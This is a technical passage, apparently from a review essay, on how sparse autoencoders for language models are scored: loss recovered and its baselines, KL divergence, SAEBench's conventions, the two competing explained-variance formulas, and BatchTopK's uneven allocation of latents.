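The two autoencoders with the highest scores also raise the loss by far the most. The feed-forward autoencoders at layers 13 and 20 both raise the loss by 0.030, but the layer 13 autoencoder scores 32.8% and the layer 20 autoencoder scores 79.1%, because deleting layer 20's output raises the loss about three times as much. Even among feed-forward autoencoders, then, scores are comparable only if they come from the same layer.

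When the gap between the baseline and original losses is small, scores spread apart instead of crowding together. Deleting the attention output at layer 13 raises the loss by only 0.014, so a difference of 0.001 in loss changes the score by seven percentage points. Two Gated autoencoders there, with L0 values of 13 and 28, score 77% and 64%, though their losses differ by only 0.0018. It is unusual for the denser autoencoder to score lower, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute such irregularities in their curves to training difficulties.

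*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compares JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B and plots the results separately for the residual stream, feed-forward outputs and attention outputs. Readers can compare designs within one part of the model without ranking the parts against each other.

### Pretraining compute as a yardstick

Gao and colleagues objected that zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that an autoencoder can explain the model's behaviour very poorly and still score well. Their largest autoencoder for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% against zero ablation. They proposed measuring how much pretraining compute a language model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 running on the reconstructions. For this autoencoder, it was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

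Calculating this share requires a curve that relates loss to training compute, fitted to models of different sizes from the same family. Researchers find the compute at which the curve matches the model's loss with reconstructions, then divide it by the full model's compute. OpenAI had a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but few outside groups have a similar series for the models they study.

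The two figures for GPT-4 differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. A model with a tenth of the compute would have only about 12% more of this loss. If a better autoencoder halved the increase in loss, loss recovered would rise from 98.2% to 99.1%, while the compute share would rise from 10% to about 30%. The compute measure therefore separates good autoencoders much better, but for the same reason a small error in the loss or the fitted curve changes the result a lot.

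The reader who measured Bloom's worst layer against the gap between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B made this comparison informally. EleutherAI trained both models on the same amount of text, so the smaller one used roughly 15% of the larger one's compute. The same objection applies here, because the curve and the loss with reconstructions must be measured on the same text, with the same tokenizer and context length.

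Two models with equal loss can also have different abilities. GPT-4 with damaged activations may keep knowledge that a model trained with a tenth of the compute never learned, and may fail at simple tasks that the other model does well.

The loss of a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, is another possible baseline, and it doesn't require a family of models. Gao and colleagues used it when they tested how well simple token patterns explain latents in GPT-2 small. They replaced the latents' real values with values predicted from the patterns, and in the best case GPT-2 had a lower loss than the bigram model. A bigram model's loss depends on the text and the tokenizer but not on the layer, so the same baseline could be used anywhere in a model.

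### The plain rise in loss

The simplest alternative is to omit the baseline and report L_SAE − L_intact. Gao and colleagues call this delta cross-entropy, and they subtract the intact loss because the model still has some loss even with a perfect reconstruction. In the example with losses of 3.3 and 3.6, the rise is 0.3 regardless of the ablation.

The increase in loss still depends on the language model. A stronger model's loss can rise further, because its intact loss is lower and it may rely on finer detail in the activations. A rise of 0.3 can also correspond to very different amounts of training compute in two model families.

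The rise in loss also depends on the text and the tokenizer. A rise of 0.3 per token is 0.1 per character if tokens average three characters, but 0.06 if they average five. Dividing by the average token length removes this difference. Text unlike the model's training data can make the rise negative, as at layer 27 of Gemma-7B.

Context length can affect loss recovered more than any other factor, as the 128-token cutoff in Bloom's autoencoders showed. Even when an autoencoder works equally well at every position, longer contexts give the intact model more information, some of which the reconstructions may lose.

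Finally, loss recovered depends on which tokens keep their original activations. Many later attention heads attend to the start marker, so a poor reconstruction there can harm predictions throughout the text. Karvonen and colleagues mask start, end and padding markers because some released autoencoders, such as Gemma Scope's, were never trained on them.

### KL divergence

KL divergence, which one of Hu's readers had asked for, ignores the token that actually follows. If p(v) is the intact model's probability for token v and q(v) is its probability with reconstructions, the divergence at one position is

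KL = sum over all tokens v of p(v) · ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

Researchers average this over positions. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose the intact model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of B and C. If the next token is A, the loss stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Over enough text, B or C will sometimes come next and the swap will affect the loss too, but it affects the KL divergence whichever token comes next. KL divergence should therefore give a steadier estimate from the same number of tokens, which is useful at places like Gemma-7B's layer 13 attention output, where the whole effect of ablation is 0.014.

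KL is a good measure of whether an autoencoder preserves the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the intact model confidently predicts a wrong token and the reconstruction makes it less confident, the loss improves but KL gets worse. KL is therefore the right metric in this case when the goal is to explain what the model does.

KL divergence still depends on the model, the text, the context length and which tokens are spared. It tests an autoencoder differently when the model spreads its probability over many plausible tokens than when the model nearly always puts almost all of it on one. Swapping p and q also generally changes the result. Dividing by the KL of an ablated model would give a percentage, but would bring back the choice between zero and mean ablation.

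### What loss recovered is still good for

The denominator of loss recovered is the same for every autoencoder tested at one place in one model with the same text and ablation. As long as ablation raises the loss, ranking these autoencoders by loss recovered gives the same order as ranking them by the rise in loss each one causes, and changing the baseline changes only the scale. Most papers that introduce a new design make this kind of comparison, so an unsuitable baseline doesn't invalidate their rankings.

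The score also measures the rise in loss relative to what the layer contributes. At layer 13's feed-forward output, the autoencoder raises the loss by only 0.030, but deleting that output altogether raises it by only 0.045. The score of 32.8% therefore means that the autoencoder has lost two thirds of the layer's contribution on this text. The percentage is much less informative in the residual stream, where deletion is an unreasonable baseline.

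Calculating loss recovered takes only one extra run of the model and doesn't require a family of smaller models. Its main faults disappear if a paper reports the three losses alongside the percentage, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for Gemma-7B. Readers can then calculate the increase in loss or substitute another baseline, though they still can't calculate KL divergence, which requires the full predictions.

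### Do the rankings change?

Autoencoders can rank differently by reconstruction error than by prediction loss. Gao and colleagues found that when they varied only an autoencoder's size and kept its L0 fixed, normalized MSE had a smooth power-law relationship with both the rise in loss and KL. All three measures therefore rank different sizes of one design in much the same way. But the relationship changes between designs. At an L0 of 128, TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 small raised loss less than other designs with the same MSE.

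In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) report a direct reversal. They trained two sets of autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. One set used the ordinary activations. For the other set, called ReSAEs, they predicted each later layer's activation from the previous selected layer with a linear map and an offset, then trained the autoencoder only on what this prediction missed. To reconstruct the full activation, a ReSAE adds its output to a prediction made from the previous selected layer's reconstruction.

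The team replaced the activations at all four layers and measured the loss in two ways. In one test, every autoencoder received activations from an intact run of the model. In the other, each received the activations that resulted from the earlier replacements.

| Measure on Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary autoencoders | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, K from 40 to 320 | 82.3% to 90.2% | 78.0% to 86.4% |
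| Loss, intact inputs | Higher at every K | Lower at every K |
| Loss, inputs altered by earlier replacements | Lower at the smallest K | Lower at K = 160 and 320 |

The ordinary autoencoders explain more variance than the ReSAEs at every sparsity level, but the ReSAEs always raise the loss less when the inputs are intact. At K = 320, they raised it from 2.260 to 2.398. When the inputs are altered, which type raises the loss less depends on K. Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs preserve more of what the model uses even though they reproduce less of the variance.

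However, their comparison favours ReSAEs by letting them use more latents. The replacement at layer 18 overwrites the whole residual stream, so with intact inputs the final loss depends only on the reconstruction written there. An ordinary autoencoder builds that reconstruction from K latents, while a ReSAE adds its own K latents to a prediction based on the three earlier reconstructions, so up to 4K latents contribute. Some of the ReSAE's advantage may come from those extra latents. Also, if the explained variance is an average over the four layers, it includes three reconstructions that don't affect this loss.

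In the same experiments, the rises in loss measured at single layers could not be added together to give the combined rise. For the ordinary autoencoders, replacing all four layers in sequence raised the loss by much less than the sum of the four separate rises, especially at low K. For the ReSAEs, the combined rise was much closer to the sum at K = 80 and above.

Other measures of quality can reverse the ranking again. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific concepts at several levels, recovered less loss than TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. But in the usual L0 range, they scored best on five of the eight metrics, mainly those that test whether single latents match known concepts and keep different concepts separate.

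## SAEBench and the two formulas for explained variance

Karvonen and colleagues could rank Matryoshka autoencoders against other designs because they had trained every design and scored it with the same code. They released a beta of that code, SAEBench, on 10 December 2024 and published a fuller version with a paper in March 2025. SAEBench settled most of the conventions that earlier papers had left open. But its online guide describes explained variance only in words, and before the paper appeared, a researcher plotted SAEBench's scores next to his own and drew a wrong conclusion.

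### One training recipe

The March release covers seven autoencoder designs: basic ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and P-anneal, whose penalty starts as L1 and moves closer to a count of active latents during training. The team trained each design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the residual streams of Pythia-160M at layer 8 and Gemma-2-2B at layer 12. For each combination, they aimed for six L0 values, doubling from 20 to 640. That makes 252 configurations, and the paper reports over 200 autoencoders.

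Every autoencoder was trained on the same 500 million tokens from the Pile, in the same order and in contexts of 1,024 tokens. Differences between designs on the resulting plots therefore cannot be due to the training text or the amount of training.

Like DeepMind with Gemma Scope, the SAEBench team scaled the activations to an average squared norm of 1 for training and folded the constant into the weights afterwards. Readers therefore don't have to guess the unit of a sparsity coefficient or look for a missing constant.

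Only the TopK family meets its L0 targets exactly. For the other designs, the team had to guess a coefficient and sometimes missed the target, so a Gated and a TopK autoencoder with the same target can appear at different points on the horizontal axis.

None of this applies to an autoencoder that someone else trained. Its owner must fold in any scaling constant before running SAEBench. An autoencoder for per-token normalized activations, such as OpenAI's, still needs its own preprocessing code.

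### One evaluation script

SAEBench calculates its core metrics on OpenWebText, cut into contexts of 128 tokens. If Bloom and Marks had both used SAEBench's script, they would have agreed about Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders, because neither would have tested them beyond position 128. An autoencoder that fails on longer documents can therefore get an excellent score, and the output includes no warning.

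The test setting can also favour autoencoders from outside SAEBench. SAEBench's own were trained on 1,024-token contexts, so only an eighth of their training tokens came from the positions the test covers. For an autoencoder trained on 128-token contexts, all of them did. The test also uses text from OpenWebText, which favours autoencoders trained on that dataset over the SAEBench suite, which was trained on the Pile. Either advantage is indistinguishable from a better design on the plot.

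The samples are large enough for most purposes. SAEBench computes loss recovered on 3,200 sequences (about 410,000 tokens) and the sparsity statistics on 32,000 (about 4.1 million tokens). Marks's sample of 8,192 tokens missed many of Bloom's rarer latents. In 4.1 million tokens, a latent that fires independently on one token in a million has about a 2% chance of never firing.

SAEBench masks start, end and padding tokens in all its evaluations, which settles whether to count the start token. But it masks only these special tokens, so in a model like Qwen-2.5-7B, huge activations at ordinary tokens would still dominate explained variance.

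SAEBench always uses zero ablation, not mean ablation, as the baseline for loss recovered. Scores for the residual stream still cluster near 100%. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, published detailed SAEBench output that shows how large the gap between the original and ablated loss is. They tested whether existing autoencoders still worked on Gemma-2-2B after pruning set half the weights in its attention and feed-forward layers to zero. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 12 raised the loss from 3.125 to 12.438. The ablated loss equals that of uniform guessing to the precision of the output, so this ablation evidently left no position intact, unlike DeepMind's at layer 13 of Gemma-7B.

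SAEBench also reports KL divergence, both raw and as a score relative to zero ablation. Karvonen and colleagues needed the score for a language model with random, untrained weights, where loss recovered is meaningless because the intact model predicts no better than a damaged one. They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 10 of both the untrained and the trained Pythia-1B. The autoencoders for the trained model had a higher raw KL but a better score, because ablation changed the trained model's predictions much more. The paper's formula also puts the altered model's probabilities first, the reverse of the more common order, so its raw KL values can't be compared directly with values computed with the intact model first.

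### When rounding decides the score

The results from Gupte and colleagues contain a problem that shared code didn't prevent. They tested four autoencoders at each place in the model: a ready-made Gemma Scope autoencoder, two copies of it with 25% and 50% of their own weights removed, and one newly trained on the pruned model. These are the results for the attention output at layer 12.

| Autoencoder | Intact loss | With reconstruction | Zero ablation | Loss recovered | KL divergence |
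|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.124 | 3.129 | 3.166 | 86.2% | 0.006 |
| 25% of weights removed | 3.125 | 3.125 | 3.172 | 100% | 0.008 |
| 50% of weights removed | 3.125 | 3.141 | 3.172 | 66.7% | 0.010 |
| Newly trained | 3.125 | 3.125 | 3.172 | 100% | 0.008 |

Removing a quarter of the autoencoder's weights raises its loss recovered to 100% but makes its KL divergence slightly worse. All the losses in the last three rows are multiples of 1/64, the spacing between neighbouring values from 2 to 4 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning. The code probably rounded the losses to this format before calculating the score. Zero ablation raises the loss by only three steps of 1/64 here, so the score for any loss between the intact and ablated values can only be 0, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%. The original autoencoder's losses aren't multiples of 1/64, so that run apparently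 used a more precise format.

Rounding affects KL divergence much less, because bfloat16 keeps small numbers to roughly the same relative precision as large ones. But the rise in loss is a small difference between two large numbers, and rounding them can erase it.

Using shared code doesn't ensure that L0 values match, either. In the residual stream, the newly trained autoencoder explained 88.3% of the variance and the original 86.7%, but an appendix gives their L0 values as 4,659 and 82. The newly trained autoencoder used more latents per token than the activation has entries (2,304), so it was hardly sparse. Gupte and colleagues conclude that pruning an existing autoencoder can replace retraining. They may be right, but their retrained autoencoders are too dense to test the claim properly.

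### What the curve failed to predict

SAEBench has eight metrics, and loss recovered is the only one that measures fidelity. The others include tests of whether a language model can describe a latent from examples, whether single latents match labelled concepts, and whether deleting a few latents removes one concept without harming others. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether a design with a better sparsity–fidelity curve also scores better on the other seven.

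Below an L0 of 100, the designs differ clearly in loss recovered on Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK scores highest, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences shrink, though P-anneal and ReLU still score lower than the others.

Matryoshka ranks only fifth of seven on this list, but it leads on five metrics. SAEBench reports a margin of 30 to 40% on two of them, feature absorption and the removal of spurious correlations. The order of other pairs also depends on the metric. For example, P-anneal consistently beats Gated on absorption, although Gated recovers more loss.

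Absorption shows why a better curve can come with worse latents. Suppose one latent stands for mammals and another for pigs. The word "pig" should activate both. An autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and keeping the mammal latent off for pigs. The reconstruction stays the same and L0 falls, so the curve improves. But the mammal latent now has an exception for pigs that someone reading its description would not expect.

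Matryoshka training works against this by requiring small groups of latents to reconstruct the activation without the more specialised latents outside the group, so a general latent can't leave gaps for a specialised one to fill. The extra requirement reduces fidelity somewhat, which would explain the Matryoshka SAE's position on the curve.

Width has a similar effect. As the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered generally improved for every design, so a team that judged by the curve alone would tend to pick the widest autoencoder. But absorption got worse for every design (only slightly for Matryoshka), and the score for removing spurious correlations fell for most.

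These results are good evidence that the curve isn't enough, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often has no advantage. Its lead in removing spurious correlations also disappears in Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model capturing the tested concepts less well. The tests require labelled concepts, so they cover only a small fraction of each autoencoder's latents.

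In the December release, ReLU autoencoders showed less absorption than other designs, but in the March release they showed the most. Between the releases, Karvonen and colleagues switched their ReLU training from the 2023 recipe in *Towards Monosemanticity* to Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. They believe the earlier autoencoders had scored well because many of their latents never fired. Two papers that compare a new design with "the standard ReLU autoencoder" can therefore be using quite different baselines.

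### Clustering on the same plot

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts autoencoders, also publishes the SAEBench scores. Stefan Heimersheim, who had measured the growth of residual stream norms with Turner, used the scores for a weekend experiment between SAEBench's beta release and its paper. He was a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and described the result under his pseudonym in *StefanHex's Shortform*.

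He started from a common argument for sparse autoencoders. They explain most of the variance in activations with a limited number of latents per token, which suggests that activations are sums of a few features. But activations might instead fall into clusters, and an autoencoder could then score well by learning where the clusters are. K-means clustering can test this. It sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with the average of its group, which amounts to an autoencoder with an L0 of 1, in which latents never combine. If clustering explains as much variance as a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder's high score is not evidence that activations are sums of features.

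Heimersheim clustered activations from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 and 16,384 groups to match the widths of SAEBench's December autoencoders for that model. He used the same text and context length as SAEBench. He calculated the clustering scores himself and took the autoencoder scores from Neuronpedia.

Clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only autoencoders with an L0 above 100 could match. This result would have counted against sparse autoencoders, but Heimersheim warned that he might have missed a difference between the two sets of numbers.

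Josh Engels, another interpretability researcher, tried to reproduce the result and got only 60%. He had already doubted it because a TopK autoencoder, even with a small K, should do at least as well as clustering. He found that Heimersheim's code, like Bloom's a year earlier, hadn't subtracted the mean before calculating the variance. Heimersheim corrected this and posted both sets of scores. The table shows both sets for one million training tokens.

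| Layer | Clusters | Mean not subtracted | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

By the same arithmetic as for Bloom's autoencoders, these scores imply that the squared length of the mean is 29% of the variance at layer 3 and 43% at layer 4. Bloom's description of his recalculation implied less than about 15% for layer 7 of GPT-2. Heimersheim called the correction minor, which is reasonable for layer 3 but understates it for layer 4.

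The other set of numbers had a larger problem. Heimersheim had used the ratio of averages, while SAEBench and SAELens used the average of ratios, which divides token by token before averaging. Engels pointed out this difference too.

Both problems favoured clustering, because the missing mean raised its scores and the average of ratios lowered the autoencoders' scores. If switching to the average of ratios doubles the unexplained share, an autoencoder that explains 90% of the variance by the ratio of averages is listed on Neuronpedia at 80%. It then seems worse than clustering with a score of 87%, although it explains more.

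Heimersheim withdrew the claim and redrew the plot with the ratio of averages for every point. In the new plot, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, and autoencoders often explained more than 90%. Clustering did about as well as the basic ReLU autoencoders but worse than the better designs. He no longer considered the result evidence for or against sparse autoencoders.

He also tried a mixed method, in which the directions of greatest variance (the principal components) describe part of each activation and clusters describe the rest. With 100 components and 3,996 clusters, it explained 94.1% of the variance at layer 3 and 86.0% at layer 4. He judged this roughly as good as basic autoencoders at a similar L0, so even in the corrected comparison the autoencoders had no clear advantage.

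It is unclear how far this extends to other models. Heimersheim thought the autoencoders for Pythia-70M might be weak. When Engels clustered GPT-2's activations into 3,072 groups, he got about 87%, compared with about 95% for an autoencoder with 32 active latents. He expected clustering to do worse on larger models, where one activation may belong to several clusters.

Heimersheim also reported that clustering random data explained 70% to 85% of the variance, but warned readers not to trust this result because he hadn't checked the code. If it is right, the random data can't have varied equally in all directions. Choosing one of 16,384 clusters conveys at most 14 bits, which is enough to explain only about 4% of the variance of 512 independent, equally variable entries. Most of the data's variance would have to lie in a few directions, as it often does in real activations. A high clustering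 score would then reflect little more than that uneven spread.

### A bug or a definition?

Heimersheim then warned publicly that people were using different formulas under the same name. One commenter said they would be very surprised if the average of ratios were a deliberate definition, arguing that it isn't a fraction of the variance and that its denominators can be close to zero. They also linked to a line of SAELens code that seemed to sum the errors and the variances separately before dividing, as the ratio of averages requires.

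Heimersheim replied that the line summed over the entries of each activation, not over tokens. The code then stored one ratio per token and averaged the ratios later. The commenter accepted this. The difference from the textbook formula is easy to miss because the line looks the same unless the reader knows which dimension the sum runs over.

Heimersheim also preferred the ratio of averages. He and fellow researcher Lucius Bushnaq couldn't think of any natural quantity that the other formula corresponds to. But he had the impression that people regarded the two as alternative definitions, so he didn't call either one a bug.

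Someone worried about a few enormous activations might deliberately choose the average of ratios. Calling it "explained variance" is harder to defend, because readers will assume the statistical definition, as Heimersheim did.

### Why the two formulas usually agree on rankings

Heimersheim plotted the two formulas' values against each other for many autoencoders and found that the unexplained shares of variance were nearly proportional within a layer, though the factor differed between layers 3 and 4. He concluded that either formula gives much the same comparison between autoencoders, as long as everyone uses the same one.

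He explained the pattern by supposing that an autoencoder does neither systematically better nor systematically worse near the mean. A short derivation shows where the factor could come from. Let e be a token's squared error and D its squared distance from the mean. The ratio of averages is avg(e) ÷ avg(D), and the average of ratios is avg(e/D). If a token's error has nothing to do with its distance, the second becomes avg(e) × avg(1/D), and dividing it by the first leaves

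avg(D) × avg(1/D)

The factor depends only on the activations, not on the autoencoder. It is 1 if all tokens lie equally far from the mean and larger otherwise. It reaches 2 if half the tokens lie about 2.4 times as far from the mean as the other half, so the factor can be large without enormous activations. It would instead be 1 if relative error were unrelated to distance from the mean, so real autoencoders presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

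This argument fails if the autoencoders treat distant tokens differently. Training on raw squared error minimizes the numerator of the ratio of averages. Training on per-token normalized activations gives every token equal weight, which is closer to minimizing the average of ratios. A comparison between autoencoders trained in these two ways could therefore depend on the formula, even within one layer. SAEBench's suite avoids this problem because the team normalized with one constant for all tokens throughout.

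Pooling activations from several layers raises the same weighting problem. A reader asked Heimersheim how to score a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder variant that reconstructs several layers at once. He advised against joining the layers into one long vector, because their norms and variances can differ greatly. He suggested calculating the score for each layer separately and averaging only if the results are similar.

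### How the code changed

During the discussion, Heimersheim was in touch with the SAEBench team about changing the formula or offering both. SAEBench adopted a new definition within about half a year. When Gupte and colleagues published their results in July 2025, SAEBench's output included both "explained variance" and "explained variance (legacy)", which they describe as a "previously used, incorrect" formula. For SAELens, Heimersheim had said only that he would probably make the same change.

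The paper reports both values for every autoencoder, so readers can see how the change of formula affected the results. The last column is the legacy formula's unexplained share divided by the new formula's.

| Place in pruned Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Autoencoder | Explained variance | Legacy | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Original | 86.7% | 73.4% | 2.00 |
| | 25% of weights removed | 86.7% | 73.0% | 2.03 |
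| | 50% of weights removed | 82.8% | 66.4% | 1.95 |
| | Newly trained | 88.3% | 77.3% | 1.94 |
| Attention output | Original | 80.2% | 70.8% | 1.47 |
| | 25% of weights removed | 79.3% | 69.9% | 1.45 |
| | 50% of weights removed | 72.7% | 60.9% | 1.43 |
| | Newly trained | 85.9% | 79.7% | 1.44 |
| Feed-forward output | Original | 63.1% | 57.7% | 1.15 |
| | 25% of weights removed | 63.3% | 55.9% | 1.20 |
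| | 50% of weights removed | 53.9% | 44.7% | 1.20 |
| | Newly trained | 75.0% | 69.9% | 1.20 |

Gupte and colleagues don't write out either formula, but their numbers fit Heimersheim's account. If a formula is a ratio of averages, dividing the MSE by the unexplained share of variance should give the same variance for every autoencoder at the same place in the model. With the new formula, the four residual stream autoencoders give variances between 12.5 and 12.8 per entry, a spread that rounding can explain. With the legacy formula, the variances spread by about 4%, more than rounding can explain. Failing to subtract the mean can't account for the difference between the formulas, because it would have made the legacy scores higher, and all twelve are lower.

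The factor is nearly constant at each place, as Heimersheim found for Pythia-70M. It holds even for the newly trained autoencoders, which use thousands of latents per token. The one outlying feed-forward value, 1.15, comes from a run in which the intact model's loss was 5.06 instead of 3.125, so that run must have used different text or a different version of the model.

That run also appears to reverse a ranking. For the feed-forward output, the original autoencoder scores 0.2 percentage points lower than the one with 25% of its weights removed under the new formula, but 1.8 points higher under the old one. The intact loss differs between the two runs, so the reversal is little evidence about the formulas.

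In a cleaner example, the two formulas rank the newly trained autoencoders for the residual stream and the attention output in opposite orders. The residual stream autoencoder explains more variance by the new formula (88.3% to 85.9%) but less by the legacy formula (77.3% to 79.7%). The weights, text and code are the same in both comparisons, but switching from the new formula to the legacy one multiplies the unexplained share by 1.94 for the residual stream and by 1.44 for the attention output.

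The change also affects comparisons over time. The original residual stream autoencoder would have scored 73.4% under the old code and scores 86.7% under the new code. Someone who takes a baseline from an early 2025 plot and scores a new autoencoder with the current version could report a gain of 13 percentage points even if the new autoencoder is no better.

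## Mid-2025 to 2026: audits, new benchmarks and current reporting

SAEBench's corrected formula gave researchers one definition of explained variance to copy, but papers from 2026 still differ in what they measure and how fully they describe it. Researchers also began to ask whether a better reconstruction score means better latents.

### Six papers from 2026

The six papers compared here were picked for their differences, so they show the range of practice but not how common each choice is. Three have come up before: *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, the feature starvation paper by Chaudhry and colleagues, and Delisle and Tan's study of massive activations. Of the other three, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is about emotion in synthetic speech, *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler,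 2026) presents a new encoder, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents a benchmark built on artificial data.

| Paper | Activations the autoencoder receives | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft study | Training-set mean subtracted, no scaling | Explained variance, with no formula beside it |
| Du and colleagues | Learned offset subtracted; main text mentions no scaling | None in the main text |
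| Chaudhry and colleagues | Each token scaled to length √d | Explained variance from the variance of the residual |
| Delisle and Tan | Normalized token by token for OpenAI's autoencoders only | FVU, in total and outside the dominant direction |
| Naihin and Stambler | Learned offset subtracted; norms differ by layer | Explained variance; the formula and the wording can be read differently |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Artificial vectors with an average norm of 28 | Explained variance as a ratio of averages, written out in full |

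The aircraft study reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images. It subtracts the average training activation from both the training and test activations, so the test mean is close to zero if the two sets are similar. The uncentred formula and the ratio of averages then give nearly the same result, so it hardly matters which one the code used.

A third and more important possibility is that the 0.9978 came from the function in scikit-learn, a Python library, that is also called "explained variance score". In that case, a constant error on the test images wouldn't have lowered it, because by default the function computes the variance of the residual separately for each entry and averages the results. For the four hand-worked activations with a constant error added, the function gives 93.1%, while the ratio of averages gives 67.5%.

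Naihin and Stambler give a formula, one minus the ratio of average squared error to variance, which looks like the ratio of averages. But they add that the score is "computed per token and aggregated", which could describe the average of ratios. They say they follow SAEBench, but its output has included both formulas.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave no such doubt. They give the ratio of averages and define its denominator as well:

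R² = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) ÷ (average of ‖a‖² − ‖average of a‖²)

Here a is the activation and â is its reconstruction. The second term in the denominator subtracts the mean, the step that was missing from both Bloom's and Heimersheim's code.

The papers also use different tokens, sometimes for good reason. Du and colleagues trained only on activations from the steps in which the speech model generates sound tokens, leaving out the text and reference recordings that the model receives first. They did this because they planned to alter activations only during generation. An error measured on those tokens suits their purpose, but it isn't comparable with an error averaged over all positions.

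There is still no single convention for reporting the effect on a language model's predictions. Delisle and Tan report the raw increase in loss, while Naihin and Stambler use SAEBench's loss recovered. Naihin and Stambler's main autoencoders all score between 0.991 and 0.993, but these scores are of little use for comparing them, since residual stream scores are close to 1 whatever the design.

### How BatchTopK divides latents between tokens

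L0 has needed less explanation than the other metrics because it simply counts active latents. But the count is averaged over tokens, so two autoencoders with the same L0 can distribute their active latents very differently.

A standard encoder takes the dot product of each latent's weights with the activation, so an activation with three times the norm produces values three times as large. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across all the tokens in a batch, so tokens with larger activation norms tend to get more latents.

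Suppose a batch has two tokens and the dataset mean is zero. The first activation is a sum of four latents at right angles to each other, with sizes 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The second activation is the same but three times as long. With an average of two latents per token, BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 3, 1.8 and 1.2 from the long token and 1 from the short one.

| Latents kept | Short token, unexplained | Long token, unexplained | Both, ratio of averages | Both, average of ratios |
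|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two each | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| One and three | 35.9% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 19.2% |

L0 is 2 in both rows. The unequal split cuts the unexplained share by more than half under the ratio of averages, because the long token's errors count nine times as much, but raises it under the average of ratios. A comparison of TopK and BatchTopK at equal L0 could therefore depend on which formula the code uses, even when both autoencoders have learned identical latents.

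Naihin and Stambler found that some tokens use far more latents than others. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with an average of 80 active latents per token on layer 18 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In the standard design, one group of tokens, which they picked out by the latents active in a second autoencoder, had 328 active latents each. If a fifth of all tokens used that many, the rest would have to average 18 to keep the overall average at 80.

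Most of these extra latents seemed to respond to activation length. The standard autoencoder had 55,789 latents with no counterpart in the second one, and 86% of their activity was on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. Qwen3 rescales the residual stream at the input to each layer, so its layers make little use of length. In a separate test without an autoencoder, swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

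The second autoencoder used the design that Naihin and Stambler propose, which replaces the usual encoder value with

e^b · ‖x‖^a · cos(x, w) + bias

The cosine measures how well the activation x, after subtracting the decoder's offset, aligns with the latent's weights w. The exponent a, learned during training, sets how much length affects the result. At a = 1, the encoder matches the standard one apart from a constant, and at a = 0, length has no effect. A single exponent shared by all latents settled at 0.26. When each latent had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

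With separate exponents, the new design explained 77.1% of the variance, compared with 77.0% for the standard one. But the single latent that best predicted a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, was right 81.3% of the time on average in the new design, compared with 66.7% in the standard one. None of the usual fidelity metrics showed this difference.

Competition between tokens explains only part of the gain. With an ordinary TopK rule, where each token has its own budget, the new design still gained 5 to 7 percentage points. The gain was 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in deep layers of models that use full layer normalization. The standard design was better at detecting sentiment. When another language model judged whether individual latents were interpretable, all the designs scored about 20%. The evidence for the new design is therefore strongest on Qwen3 and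 on tasks like those in the test.

Naihin and Stambler also scored the longest quarter of activation vectors separately. The standard autoencoder's reconstructions of these vectors were 9.5 times as long as the originals, and its explained variance was −18,400%. They attribute the difference from the overall 77.0% to dividing each quarter's error by the variance within that quarter.

The denominator can't explain the whole gap between the overall score of 77.0% and the longest quarter's score of −184. Let V be the total variance. If 77.0% is a ratio of averages, the average error is 0.23V, so the longest quarter's average error is at most 0.92V, even if the other quarters have no error. A score of −184 would then require the variance within that quarter to be below 0.5% of V, so a quarter of all tokens would need almost identical activations, which is implausible for ordinary text. Even then,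 reconstructions 9.5 times too long would produce an error of about 72V, far above the 0.92V limit. The two scores almost certainly come from different tokens or different calculations.

Activation norm also affected training, although the new encoder is largely insensitive to it. Naihin and Stambler initialized e^b to √d, which is 64 for Qwen3-8B. This worked at layer 27, where the average norm was 407. But at layer 8 of Mistral-7B, where the average norm was 6.3, every latent stopped firing. Initializing e^b to the average norm solved the problem.

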